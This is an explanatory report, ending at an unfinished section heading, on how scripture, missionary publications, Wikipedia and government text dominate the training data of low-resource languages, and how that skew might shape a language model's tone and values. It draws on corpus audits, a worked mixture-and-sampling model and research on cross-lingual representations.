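# How religious, missionary and government text shapes language models' character in low-resource languages

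## Low-resource languages, training text and model character

A large language model learns a language from text, and for hundreds of languages most of the available text comes from Bible translations, missionary publishers, Wikipedia, governments and government news outlets. People ask these models about health, money and family in those languages, and the sources may affect the tone of the answers or the moral and political advice they contain.

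An early public sign of something like this came from Google Translate in July 2018. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported that typing "dog" 19 times and translating it from Māori into English produced a passage about the Doomsday Clock, the end times and the return of Jesus. Strings of the syllable "ag", entered as Somali, produced English sentences about the "sons of Gershon", the "name of the LORD" and cubits. Fortune covered the episode on 21 July in *Google Translate's AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies* (Kelleher, 2018), and the New Zealand outlet Newshub covered it in *Google Translate turns te reo Māori into apocalyptic warning* (2018). The reports differ in small details (Kelleher gives Irish where Motherboard gives Somali, and Newshub says "dog" was typed 18 times) but agree on what the system did.

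The lasting explanation for the religious output was that Google had trained the system largely on scripture, but in 2018 this was conjecture. Alexander Rush, then at Harvard, told Motherboard that a neural translation system learns from pairs of matching texts to always produce something fluent, so nonsense input yields fluent output unrelated to it. This didn't explain why the output was religious. Sean Colbath of BBN Technologies suggested that Google might have used the Bible as training text for Somali, Hawaiian and Māori, because it exists in a great many languages and these three have little other translated text. Rush agreed that this could explain some of the outputs. Google's spokesman attributed the outputs to nonsense input and declined to say whether the training material included religious texts.

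The Somali outputs fit the conjecture well, since Motherboard matched them to particular verses of Exodus and Numbers. The Māori output fits less well because it mentions the Doomsday Clock, which atomic scientists devised in 1947. If that sentence had a source at all, it was more likely a modern religious tract than scripture.

The system in this episode, Google Translate in 2018, was also a translator with no character of its own to alter. The input was meaningless, and the strange text was in English. The outputs suggest contamination, in which words or phrases from a training source turn up in output where they do not belong. It is harder to tell whether a present-day assistant answering a sensible question in Somali takes anything from its Somali sources.

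### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text to train on, however many people speak it. The number of speakers is often a poor guide to the amount of text. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counted the models available for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models and datasets. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers accounted for only about 30% of the variation in the number of models (on a logarithmic scale). Nigerian Pidgin, with some 85 million speakers, had ten models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. A count of models measures developers' effort rather than text, but Quechua shows the same mismatch in resources more generally. One of the papers examined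 in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu and colleagues, 2024) calls it low-resource although millions of people speak it.

There is no agreed threshold for calling a language low-resource. *In Data or Invisible* (2026) notes that most studies divide languages into high- and low-resource by criteria that vary a lot and that few authors quantify. The most useful account for this report is *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, which treats a language's resources as the volume, quality and diversity of its text. Diversity matters most here because a language may have a fair amount of text, nearly all of it from one kind of source. *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages* (Lignos, Holley and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Inuktitut, which 35,000 to 40,000 people speak in the Canadian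 Arctic. It has enough translated government text for a shared research competition in machine translation, but few labelled datasets for any other task.

Researchers often call Persian low-resource, yet one Persian corpus holds 72.9 billion tokens (the words and word-pieces that a model reads). Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026), in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*, argue that the shortage in Persian is of labelled data, above all in specialist fields and on which answers people prefer. Persian is not low-resource by the definition above, so findings about it do not automatically carry over to languages that are.

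Developers take most pretraining text from the web, where languages are very unevenly represented. In the July 2026 crawl by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, English was the main language of 40.6% of pages and Arabic of 0.65%, according to Mortazavi and colleagues. A table in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) lists English at 18.5% of the world's speakers and Arabic at 4.1%. English's share of pages is therefore more than twice its share of speakers, while Arabic's is about a sixth. Many other languages have an even smaller share of pages than Arabic.

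Other counting methods give different figures for English. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) reports English on 49.5% of websites in mid-August 2026. *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026), by OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, finds that only 22% of pages on the million most visited sites are in English. It uses a program designed to account for multilingual sites. The gap reflects a real dispute about method. For language models, the crawl figure is the most relevant of the three because developers train on crawls.

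### Pretraining and post-training

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns from a very large corpus to predict how a document continues. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post by researchers at Anthropic, point out that predicting text well requires some representation of its writer. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, the model needs to represent how Obama speaks and what he wants. By the same reasoning, a model that must continue thousands of sermons will acquire a representation of a preacher. At this stage the model only continues text and has no settled way of answering anyone.

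Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant with a chosen character. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps for a Swiss model whose developers published the whole training recipe. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on pairs of prompts and good answers, and learns to follow instructions, keep track of a conversation and match its formality to the user. In the second step, alignment, the developers score alternative answers to the same prompt, partly for general quality and partly against a written charter of values, and train the model to favour the kind that scores well.

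Marks and colleagues think a model's character depends on its pretraining text as well as its post-training. On their account, pretraining supplies a large repertoire of characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, though they are unsure how complete the account is. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives this some support. Directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits appear early in pretraining, and the same directions still steer the model's behaviour after post-training, which changes how they are expressed but does not erase them.

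A training experiment also indicates that pretraining text can shift a model's values in ways that post-training does not remove. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person moral reflections, written to fit a constitution, into about a tenth of the pretraining documents of small models (up to 3 billion parameters). All versions then went through identical post-training. In moral dilemmas, the models trained on the reflections from the start favoured truthfulness and justice, while the others favoured learning and creativity. The benefits shrank when the post-training data did not match the character expressed in the reflections. The reflections were also uniform and written for the purpose, which makes them a much more consistent influence than scripture or state news that happens to be in a web crawl.

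Post-training data covers fewer languages than pretraining data. Even Apertus, whose developers made a point of serving many languages, drew its pretraining text from 1,811 languages but its post-training data from only 149. The dedicated African-language set contributed 7,339 of about 4.18 million fine-tuning examples, or less than 0.2%. The developers also included about 943,000 examples for regional and low-resource languages, but about 94% of these are questions and answers drawn from Wikipedia.

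Post-training data is scarce in low-resource languages partly because one source of it, public logs of chatbot conversations, is mostly in English. In a sample of 600 conversations from a well-known collection, *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) found 76.3% in English and only one each in Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian. Developers can instead translate English datasets, fill in templates or have people write examples by hand, the three methods that *Pragyaan* (2025), a project on Indian languages, identifies in earlier work.

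Doing this well is laborious even for well-resourced languages. To build a freely usable collection in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-SFT*, had to reject 45 of 59 candidate datasets because of their licences or the origin of their text. For the translated sets, a native or near-native linguist developed the instructions for each target language, and a separate reviewer checked samples blind in repeated rounds. Two annotators with university training in the language then graded further samples. Projects in low-resource languages rarely have such people available or the budget to pay them.

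In a low-resource language, a model may read a good deal of scripture or official prose during pretraining but then see almost no examples of how an assistant should talk during later training. It has to rely on cross-lingual transfer, applying what it learned in one language to another, to carry over the character that developers shaped mainly in English.

### Sounding like a sermon and advising like one

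A domain is the kind of source a text comes from, such as scripture, news, law or conversation. A language has a domain skew when one or a few domains dominate its training text. A register is the style of language tied to a situation, such as a sermon, a legal notice or a chat. Scripture is a domain, but a model can use a scriptural register to write about an unrelated subject, such as plumbing.

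A model's values are the moral and political preferences it shows in its judgments and advice. Its values and its register can each change without the other. Suppose a woman writes, in a low-resource language, that her elder brother has not spoken to her since they divided their late father's land. One model replies in the style of a sermon, with a blessing on those who mend quarrels. It then advises her to ring him, ask a cousin they both trust to sit in, and put the boundary in writing. Another model replies casually that this sounds hard, that families do this, and that she should try not to lose sleep. It then advises her to apologise and accept whatever her brother decides, because he is the eldest son.

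The pulpit answer expresses ordinary values in an odd register, so a check for religious vocabulary would flag it even though it is harmless. The same check would pass the friendly answer, which promotes obedience in everyday language and might lead her to lose the land.

Neither reply is enough to establish a persona, the stable character a model shows across its answers, including its tone, its description of itself and its attitude to the user. Minder and colleagues compare this to a person who writes formally at work and casually to friends but remains one persona, because they still respond to each situation in the same way. They count values as part of a persona, but this section names the two separately because the quarrel over the land shows that tone and advice need different tests. If the pulpit model also preached when asked about bicycle repair and tax forms, and called itself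 a servant of the Lord, that behavior would be part of its persona.

Drift is a change in persona or values in one language caused by the mix of sources in that language. A difference between languages is therefore not enough to show drift. Suppose the friendly model recommends obedience in this language and negotiation in English. The difference might come from the sources, but it might also come from a clumsy translation of the question, a poor grasp of the language, or wording that signalled the woman wanted to give way.

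### Three separate questions

Whether religious, missionary and government text shapes the character of models in low-resource languages is really three questions:

1. Is the training text in these languages skewed towards a few domains?
2. Does the skew reach the model's behaviour?
3. Is the result wrong for the people who speak the language?

Researchers can answer the question about skew by counting, but only if they can see the text, and outsiders often cannot. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone may download, often reveal little about their training data beyond its size.

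To show that skewed training text affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change that text and keep the rest of the training the same. This kind of evidence is much stronger for state media than for scripture. Influence from other languages also makes the effect harder to isolate. Nicholas and Bhatia warn that multilingual models carry English associations into contexts where they may not belong. They give the example of a model that links "dove" with peace in every language, although the Basque word for dove can be an insult. An odd answer in a low-resource language may therefore come from English text rather than from anything in that language.

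Judging whether the result is wrong for the speakers requires a standard, and the English answer cannot simply serve as one, for the reason Nicholas and Bhatia give. In many communities a blessing is ordinary politeness, and an assistant that never used one would sound foreign or cold. A devout speaker may welcome the pulpit tone that her secular nephew finds absurd. The advice to obey an elder brother is harder to excuse as a matter of manners, but speakers of the same language will disagree about that too, and a corpus of mostly scripture or official news is poor evidence of what most of them think.

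## What the text in low-resource languages consists of

In public collections of web text, most languages get more than half their documents from Bible sites or Wikipedia, mostly Bible sites. In many languages with somewhat more text, news is the main source instead. Text from parliaments, courts and ministries is very important in a few languages, but the large audits do not count it.

### Why there is so much scripture

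Christian missionaries translate the Bible to win converts, and Protestants in particular have insisted since the Reformation on giving people scripture in their own language. Hutchinson (2024), in *Modeling the Sacred*, a study of how language researchers use religious texts, notes that some other religions give one language a special standing for their sacred texts. Followers of those religions have less reason to translate the texts into every local language.

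Researchers have found Bible translations convenient, for reasons Hutchinson takes from a 1999 paper by Philip Resnik and two colleagues. The Bible exists in more than 2,000 languages, often in several versions per language, and its translators take great care. Electronic copies are easy to get, and researchers have generally treated the text as free to use.

Bible translations share the same books, chapters and verse numbers, so a program can pair Genesis 4:8 in Fon, a language of Benin, with Genesis 4:8 in English by verse number alone. Developers of translation systems need such pairs. But Hutchinson, citing the linguists Nicholas Evans and Hans-Jürgen Sasse, notes that parallel Bibles help with "arise!" and "Cain fought with Abel", but not with concepts particular to the speakers' own culture.

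To see how common the practice is, Hutchinson searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language technology, in August 2023. He ran each search ten times because the archive's search engine gives a different total each time. "Bible" returned between 1,920 and 3,890 papers, "Quran" between 291 and 547, and "Torah" between 25 and 153. He then reviewed the first 100 results for "Bible" and kept the 88 relevant papers. Almost half (48%) dealt with at least one Indigenous language. Machine translation was the most common purpose, at 23%, and another 18% presented a new corpus or dictionary-like resource. Only five papers concerned language modelling or pretraining, so the study is better evidence about translation research than about what today's assistants are trained on.

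Missionaries also laid much of the groundwork for studying small languages. SIL International, a Bible translation organisation based in the United States, maintains the three-letter codes that most multilingual datasets use to identify languages. Hutchinson cites the linguists Lise Dobrin and Jeff Good, who argued in 2009 that universities had come to depend on SIL's technical infrastructure, partly because academics gained little in their careers from building it. They also pointed out that the most endangered languages are the least likely to get SIL's attention. Scripture is therefore unevenly available too, and some languages have no Bible or any other text.

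JW300, a corpus that Željko Agić and Ivan Vulić released in 2019, has about 100,000 sentences in each of 300 languages. The text comes from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses, mostly from the magazines *Awake!* and *Watchtower*. By March 2024 more than 180 papers had cited JW300. Masakhane, a grassroots network of African language researchers, trained translation models on the corpus until 2023, when it received legal advice that this breached copyright. Masakhane asked the Witnesses for permission, but according to Hutchinson they declined. General web crawls still collect the Witnesses' pages without anyone specifically selecting them.

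### What the audits counted

*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest audit. It covers a pretraining collection built from the non-English pages in 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, sorted into 1,868 language-script pairs. Each pair is one language in one writing system, so Arabic in Latin letters counts separately from Arabic in Arabic script.

After manually inspecting text in more than 500 languages, the team suspected that many of the collections held almost nothing but the Bible and Wikipedia. To check, they listed the sites that supplied documents in each low-resource language and averaged each site's share across all the languages. Among the most common sites, they labelled 39 as Bible sites and four as belonging to Wikipedia or its sister projects. These 43 sites supply more than half the documents in 1,320 of the 1,868 pairs, mainly because of the Bible sites.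 Wikipedia makes up a small share in most of the languages.

Of these collections, 642 have 100 documents or fewer, which is too little text to affect a model much. These tiny collections alone cannot account for the headline figure, which would mean much less if they did. Even if all 642 are among the 1,320, at least 678 of the 1,226 larger collections must also get most of their documents from the same 43 sites. The published totals do not show whether this is also true of the 474 collections with more than 1,000 documents.

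A European research project provides a partly independent check. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2 of the HPLT collection, which covers 193 languages and takes about 40% of its text from the Internet Archive and the rest from Common Crawl. Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025), in *HPLT 3.0*, repeated the count on the next version. That version starts from almost five times as much Common Crawl material and removes near-duplicate pages across the whole collection instead of within each crawl, except in three very large languages. The table gives some of the most lopsided languages in the two versions, with the number of documents in version 2. A dash means the 3.0 paper lists no figure.

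| Language | Main kind of site | Share of documents, HPLT v2 | Documents, HPLT v2 | Share of documents, HPLT 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyula | Religious | 99% | 1,390 | 90% |
| Fon | Religious | 96% | 1,226 | – |
| Bemba | Religious | 95% | 6,136 | 100% |
| Tumbuka | Religious | 94% | 4,384 | 90% |
| Chokwe | Religious | 92% | 1,196 | 98% |
| Sango | Religious | 88% | 3,161 | 93% |
| Santali | Wikipedia | 90% | 2,566 | 85% |
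| Ligurian | Wikipedia | 80% | 8,371 | 76% |
| Occitan | Wikipedia | 62% | about 190,000 | 25% |
| Crimean Tatar | News | 61% | about 123,000 | – |
| Tigrinya | News | 48% | about 65,000 | – |
| Standard Malay | Blogs | 50% | about 18.4 million | – |

The languages in the table whose largest source of text is religious sites are all African, and all have very small collections. The Fon collection has about 1.2 million words, less than two English Bibles. Crimean Tatar and Tigrinya have far more text, and their largest source is news. In large languages, usually no single kind of site dominates, though blogs often make up a sizeable share.

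Removing duplicates reduced Wikipedia's share of the text more than scripture's, because the same Wikipedia articles had appeared in many crawls. In version 2, more than 20 languages got at least a quarter of their documents from Wikipedia, but in version 3.0 only seven do. Biblical sites still supply more than half the documents in up to 25 languages, and their share rose in Chokwe and Sango.

The two papers disagree about Bemba, a major language of Zambia. Burchell and colleagues report that 95% of its documents in version 2 come from religious sites, while Oepen and colleagues report that 72% in the same version come from biblical sites and do not explain the difference. The figures might differ because "religious" is a broader category than "biblical", but the papers agree exactly on Dyula, Chokwe and Sango. By either figure, most of the Bemba text is religious.

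Counts of common phrases support the site counts. Oepen and colleagues found that the most frequent phrases in HPLT 3.0 include "god" in Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea (about 91,000 times), and "of God" in Ayacucho Quechua (about 54,000 times). In Tswana and Pedi, two languages of southern Africa, the phrase for "Jehovah's Witnesses" is among the most frequent, which points to that one publisher as a source. Gambling text also crowds out ordinary text. "Slot online" appears some 33 million times in Indonesian, and phrases about betting on football are among the most common in Javanese.

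An earlier audit gives a lower figure for scripture. In 2023, Google researchers inspected a preliminary version of their MADLAD-400 collection and found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of 498 languages (28%), according to Hutchinson. They also found significant amounts of Jehovah's Witnesses' material in 37 languages and of Latter-day Saints' material in two, but reported no language with significant amounts of the Quran. In FineWeb2, the figure for the Bible and Wikipedia together is 70% of languages. The two counts do not conflict. FineWeb2 covers nearly four times as many languages, most of the additional ones very small, and "significant amounts" is a looser standard than half of all documents.

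### How sorting by language favours scripture

Scarcity may be only part of the explanation. Before anyone can train on web text in Fon, a program has to recognise it as Fon. Penedo and colleagues used GlotLID, a classifier that recognises about 1,900 languages from short sequences of characters. They suggest that GlotLID's training text is partly responsible for the narrow results. For many languages, the Bible was the only clean text available to train it.

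A classifier trained on only scripture in a language may fail to recognise that language in other text. In *ConLID*, Foroutan, Saydaliev and colleagues (2025) trained a close copy of GlotLID on the same corpus of 2,099 languages and tested it on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the corpus does not contain. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the classifier misses text in a language or wrongly assigns other text to it. Languages with training text from mixed domains scored 0.82, and those with only the Bible scored 0.78. A training method meant to make the classifier ignore domain raised the mixed-domain score by about 0.05 but the Bible-only score by only about 0.02. The gap is modest, but the Declaration is formal, careful prose, and text messages or forum posts would probably be harder to classify.

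Later steps in the FineWeb2 pipeline can also favor text that resembles scripture. The pipeline drops pages for which the classifier's confidence is too low, pages that contain fewer than two words from a list of the language's most common words, and pages whose statistics, such as word length or punctuation, look abnormal. For several of these filters, Penedo and colleagues defined "normal" from the language's Wikipedia or, if it has none, from GlotLID's training corpus. In a language without a Wikipedia, a page is therefore more likely to be kept if it resembles a corpus that is often mostly scripture. The paper does not measure how much everyday writing is lost this way.

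Classifiers also make the opposite mistake and include text from a larger related language. In HPLT 3.0, a second, line-by-line check identified only 2% of the Sicilian collection as Sicilian and 76% as Italian. Human readers judged 66% to 75% of the Bosnian documents to be in another language, mostly Serbian. Such errors can make a small language's text look more varied than it is, because the news and shopping pages in its collection may be in the larger language.

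### Parliaments, laws and official news

FineWeb2's list of sites and the site types in the HPLT papers have no category for governments. The audits therefore don't measure what share of any language's text is official, though it must be large in some languages.

Inuktitut is the clearest example of government text in a low-resource language. Much of the translated government text that Lignos and colleagues described is the Hansard, the record of debates in the legislature of Nunavut, which appears in Inuktitut and English. HPLT v2 does not cover Inuktitut, so its tables omit this text. Members of the legislature address the chair and follow set forms, but they also argue about housing and schools, so the record uses an official register for everyday subjects too.

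The evidence for Maltese is indirect. Maltese has been an official language of the European Union since 2004, and the EU translates its laws into it. HPLT v2 holds about 1.5 million matched sentence pairs in Maltese and English, drawn from a Maltese collection of 367,000 documents, or roughly four pairs per document. Irish and Welsh, which public bodies also use alongside English, have more than five pairs per document, while Swahili has 1.4 and Bengali 0.2. A high ratio means that much of the text exists in translation, but it does not show who translated it. Xhosa, for example, has the highest ratio of these languages, at 6.4, and religious sites supply 70% of its pairs.

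For the European languages, institutions are the more likely source. Burchell and colleagues found that the EU's .eu domain was among the ten most common in the medium and large parallel collections of nearly all European languages. For the languages of Eastern European countries, the most frequent phrases usually include mentions of bodies such as the European Parliament and the European Commission. The study does not break down the Maltese text by site, however, and some of it may come from Malta's government and businesses, which also publish in both Maltese and English.

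These parallel collections matter most for translation systems. A general language model is also trained on the much larger body of text that has no English counterpart, so a translation system and an assistant trained on the same crawl may have learned quite different versions of the same language.

Some official text is also counted as news. Burchell and colleagues list regional sites of Radio Free Europe and Voice of America, both created and funded by the US government, among the outlets that supply a large share of documents in some languages. A count of news sites does not separate these outlets from independent newspapers. Finding news that a government has scripted instead requires comparing crawled pages with known state output.

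### Pages that bots and translation programs wrote

In many languages, Wikipedia is a worse source of text than its volunteer authorship and secular subjects suggest. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) cleaned the non-English editions. They first deleted characters from scripts that the language does not use, then exact duplicates of articles, and finally near-duplicates.

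Near-duplicates made up 28% of all non-English Wikipedia articles but only 8% of the characters, so they were mostly short. They came largely from editions that bots are known to have mostly written, for instance by filling a template with one place name after another. Removing exact duplicates eliminated almost 60% of the articles in the Yorùbá edition, many of which contained only the word for "Reference". Tatariya and colleagues also cite earlier work in which Yorùbá and Twi articles appeared to be written by non-native speakers, and speakers of Creole languages often could not understand sentences from their own Wikipedias.

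A large Wikipedia edition does not necessarily contain good text. When the team grouped the editions by how much text survived the cleaning, Cebuano, a large edition, fell in the bottom group, and Swedish in the one above it. The top group included 113 of the languages with the fewest resources, which the team attributed to dedicated local editors. An audit can therefore find the same share of Wikipedia text in two languages even though the text itself is very different. A model trained on thousands of templated entries about villages will learn the flat tone of an encyclopedia, with hardly any examples of how a speaker explains something.

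Machine-translated pages are harder to count. HPLT v2 discards pages whose underlying code shows that a translation program produced them, but this misses machine-translated text that someone pasted in. Burchell and colleagues acknowledge that they removed machine-made text only to a limited extent. In HPLT 3.0, readers of 23 languages marked documents that seemed unnatural, including very obvious machine translation. The estimate for Yorùbá was between 0% and 5%, but readers differ a great deal. One Czech reader marked 34% of documents as unnatural, and another marked 1%.

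Some machine-translated text is produced deliberately. Oepen and colleagues machine-translate high-quality English documents to create more training text for languages that lack it. This text influences tone and values differently from scripture, because its subjects, examples and assumptions come from English-language writers. If developers add enough of it, a model's answers in the low-resource language might resemble its English ones even without cross-lingual transfer.

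### What the labels miss

Nearly all the shares above count documents, but models learn from tokens, so the audits probably understate scripture. In HPLT v2, the ten languages with the highest religious share have a median of about 5,000 characters per document, compared with about 3,200 for the seven with the highest Wikipedia share. In a language that has both, a page of scripture therefore probably adds more tokens to training than a Wikipedia page. Developers can also train a model on some documents many times and others once, which document counts don't reflect.

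A list of sites shows who published the text but little about its subject. FineWeb2 counts the Jehovah's Witnesses' site as a Bible site, but the site also carries *Awake!*, which has articles on health, family life and nature. These articles may affect a model's character more than scripture does. A chapter of Leviticus is unlike anything a user would ask an assistant for, while an article that tells a married couple how to settle an argument has almost the same form as an assistant's answer and contains a religious organisation's view of marriage. An audit that classes both as "Bible" cannot show how much of each a model was trained on.

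The FineWeb2 list also favors publishers that work in many languages, because Penedo and colleagues averaged each site's share across languages. A diocese or local newspaper that publishes in one language would hardly register, however much of that language's text it supplied. The list contains no Islamic sites either. Religious text could therefore be more common than the figures show, especially in languages whose speakers are mostly Muslim.

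Register classifiers avoid some of these problems because they use the text of the page itself. The HPLT teams used a multilingual text model that was further trained on hand-labelled web pages. It sorts pages into nine broad classes, such as narrative, opinion, how-to and discussion, and 25 finer ones, such as news report and sermon. These classes are closer to genres than to styles, but they are a better guide than a site's name to how a text addresses its reader. In English, about 18% of documents are narrative, 6.5% discussion and 1.8% how-to pages.

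In some smaller languages, most documents are narrative: 84% in Nepali, 81% in Odia and 77% in Somali. According to Oepen and colleagues, news reports are the most common kind of narrative across the collection. Somali was one of the languages in which Google Translate produced scripture in 2018. Its web text today probably contains more news than Bible, but the Gospels are also narrative, and the published tables do not show how the classifier labels them. In Sanskrit, 34% of documents are classified as religious blogs or sermons, a religious skew that a list of Bible sites would not detect.

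The classifier reached an F1 score of 77% in the five languages it was trained on and 66% in 11 others. The HPLT v2 team applied it only to the 100 or so languages that its underlying model covers, which do not include Dyula, Fon, Bemba, Tumbuka, Chokwe or Sango. For the languages with the most scripture, where the classifier would be most useful, the only clue to the kind of text is the name of the site it came from.

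All of these figures describe public collections. The makers of the leading commercial models do not publish theirs, so for commercial assistants the audits show only what text was available to collect. A company may license books and newspapers, commission new text, translate from English, or leave out languages with only a few hundred documents. It may also crawl the same web with similar tools and get much the same mixture. Burchell and colleagues warn that the excess of religious content in smaller languages could bias models trained on their data towards that domain. This warning applies most directly to open models such as Apertus, whose developers drew on FineWeb2 for its many languages.

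## How the source of a text can reach a model's tone and values

In pretraining, a model's estimates of how likely a piece of text is move towards the frequencies in its training text. For a language l, that text is a mixture of domains:

p(x | l) = Σ_d w(l, d) · p(x | l, d)

Here x is a piece of text, w(l, d) is the share of language l's training text that comes from domain d, and p(x | l, d) is the probability of x within that domain. The shares add up to 1.

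Suppose a solemn opening like "truly, I tell you" begins 50 of every 1,000 sentences in a language's scripture and one of every 1,000 in its conversation. If the training text is 90% scripture and 10% conversation, a well-trained model will begin about 45 sentences in 1,000 this way. If the shares are reversed, it will begin about six.

The share of each source also determines who usually speaks in the text, and to whom. In scripture, prophets, kings and God address followers. In a ministry's notice, an office addresses people who have to comply. An encyclopedia hardly uses "I" or "you". If Marks and colleagues are right that a model learns a range of characters from its training text, a language whose text is mostly scripture gives the model few characters to learn beyond those in scripture.

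### How the question shifts the mixture

A model continues existing text, such as a user's question, and the question is evidence about which domain the text belongs to. By Bayes' rule, the weight of each domain d after a question c is proportional to w(l, d) · p(c | l, d), which is the domain's share multiplied by the probability of finding such a question there.

Suppose a language's training text is 98% scripture and 2% conversation. A question about a bicycle chain might be 1,000 times more likely to appear in conversation than in scripture. That makes the odds 2,000 to 98 that the source is conversation, so its weight rises from 2% to about 95%. The Bible has several quarrels between brothers over inheritance, so a question about one might be only five times more likely in conversation. Scripture would then keep about 91% of the weight.

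A skewed source should therefore matter most when users ask about subjects it covers, such as marriage, illness, death and duty, and least when they ask about unrelated subjects, such as bicycles. Meaningless input does not match any domain better than another, so the model weights each domain roughly by its share of the training text. This would explain why Google Translate became notorious in 2018 for turning strings of "ag" into scripture, but not for doing the same to ordinary Somali sentences.

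### Language sampling and repetition

Developers rarely train on languages in proportion to the text available, because English would crowd out nearly every other language. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) reports that English has about 9.7 trillion characters in mC4, a large web collection, which is more than 92,000 times as many as Yorùbá. To reduce this imbalance, developers commonly sample each language in proportion to n^α, where n is the amount of text in that language and α is between 0 and 1. Lowering α from 1 to 0 moves the mix from natural proportions to equal amounts of every language. The multilingual models XLM-R and mT5 used an α of about 0.3, and the older mBERT used about 0.7.

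Suppose English has 1 trillion tokens, another language has 10 million, and α is 0.3.

1. The small language has 10⁷ / 10¹² = 10⁻⁵ times as much text as English.
2. Raising this to the power 0.3 gives 10⁻¹·⁵, or about 0.032. The model therefore reads the small language at about 3.2% of the rate at which it reads English.
3. During one pass over the English text, the model reads about 31.6 billion tokens of the small language.
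4. Only 10 million of these are distinct, so the model goes through the whole collection about 3,160 times.

Sampling by language leaves the domain shares unchanged. If 9 million of the 10 million tokens are scripture, the model is trained on about 28.5 billion tokens of scripture and 3.2 billion of everything else, so scripture still makes up 90%. The language gets more weight in the model, but sampling doesn't add the conversations that the collection lacks.

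Chung and colleagues warn that repeating training text too many times leads to overfitting, in which a model gets better at reproducing that text and worse at predicting new text. In their experiments, the largest model clearly overfitted on Yorùbá, while a smaller one did so only in a longer training run. Overfitting on a Bible would make contamination more likely, because the model would have memorised whole verses.

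Actual training runs have repeated text fewer times than in the example. With mT5's settings and a budget of a trillion tokens, training still repeated the text in the smallest languages more than 100 times, but did not get through all the English text once.

UniMax, proposed by Chung and colleagues, limits how many times a model trains on the same text. Starting with the smallest language, it gives each an equal share of the training budget unless that would require more than a set number of passes over the language's text. In that case, the language gets only that number of passes, and the remaining budget goes to larger languages. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that repeating scarce text helps, but less each time, and its scaling law indicated that returns fall quickly after about four passes. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) therefore used a version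 of UniMax with a cap of six. Repetition also affects larger languages. *ATLAS* (2025) notes that even for Hindi and Swahili, it can be hard to get enough measurements before a training run starts repeating text.

With a cap of six, the language in the example would contribute 60 million tokens instead of 31.6 billion. Scripture would still make up 90% of them. The model would memorise less of the scripture but would also learn much less of the language, so it would rely more on what it learned from other languages.

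### Shared representations across languages

A model uses the same parameters for every language, so what it learns in one language can carry over to another, which is called cross-lingual transfer. The mixture formula leaves this out because it treats each language as if the model learned it separately. A model represents text as numbers, which it transforms in a series of layers. If a question in Somali and its English translation produce similar numbers in the middle layers, the model can use in Somali what it learned in English about answering that question.

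*LinguaMap* (2026) summarises work from 2024 and 2025 in which models such as Llama 2 appeared to pass through English-like states when neither the input nor the output was English. Willison (2025) describes Anthropic's finding that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku used similar internal circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

Models do not seem to need English text to share internal features across languages. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying English from 20% to 90% of the text. They broke the models' internal activity into features and measured how evenly each feature was active across the five languages. In the 12-layer models, the early and late layers were more specific to one language, and the middle layers were largely shared.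 The pattern was the same in a model trained without any English. However, these models had fewer than 200 million parameters, and all five languages have plenty of text.

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, seem to find the opposite. They passed the same sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French through Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, and calculated each language's average position in every layer. If a layer represented only meaning, translations of a sentence would be equally close to all three averages. But in the early, middle and late layers that the paper reports, about 98% to 99% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language. In another experiment, with more than 200 languages, a sentence's language was also easy to identify throughout the model.

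The two results are compatible. Harrasse and colleagues found shared middle layers in the same Llama model, but they measured whether individual features are active in several languages, while Martins and Dunn measured whether the language can be identified from the complete state. A state can contain both a shared meaning and a label for the language. The shared meaning would let English habits carry over, and the label would let the model learn a different habit for one language.

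Whether a model appears to "work in English" also depends on how this is measured. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared two ways of reading a model's middle layers. One converts an intermediate state directly into words, and the other checks which language's typical states it most resembles. The first method found more English than the second. In translation tests that did not involve English, Llama 2 still gave English words a fairly high probability in its intermediate layers. The effect was weaker in Aya 23, a more multilingual model, and weaker still in Apertus. Apertus is also among the models with the best-documented low-resource training text, so evidence of English-like processing in Llama 2 may not apply to the models for which the evidence about scripture is strongest.

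Languages also differ in how much they share with English. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) found that Japanese and Korean did not fully converge with the other languages tested, even in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), internal states during reasoning were less similar to English for Swahili and Telugu than for high-resource languages. Neither study tested a language like Fon or Dyula, whose web text is nearly all religious.

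### How far post-training carries over

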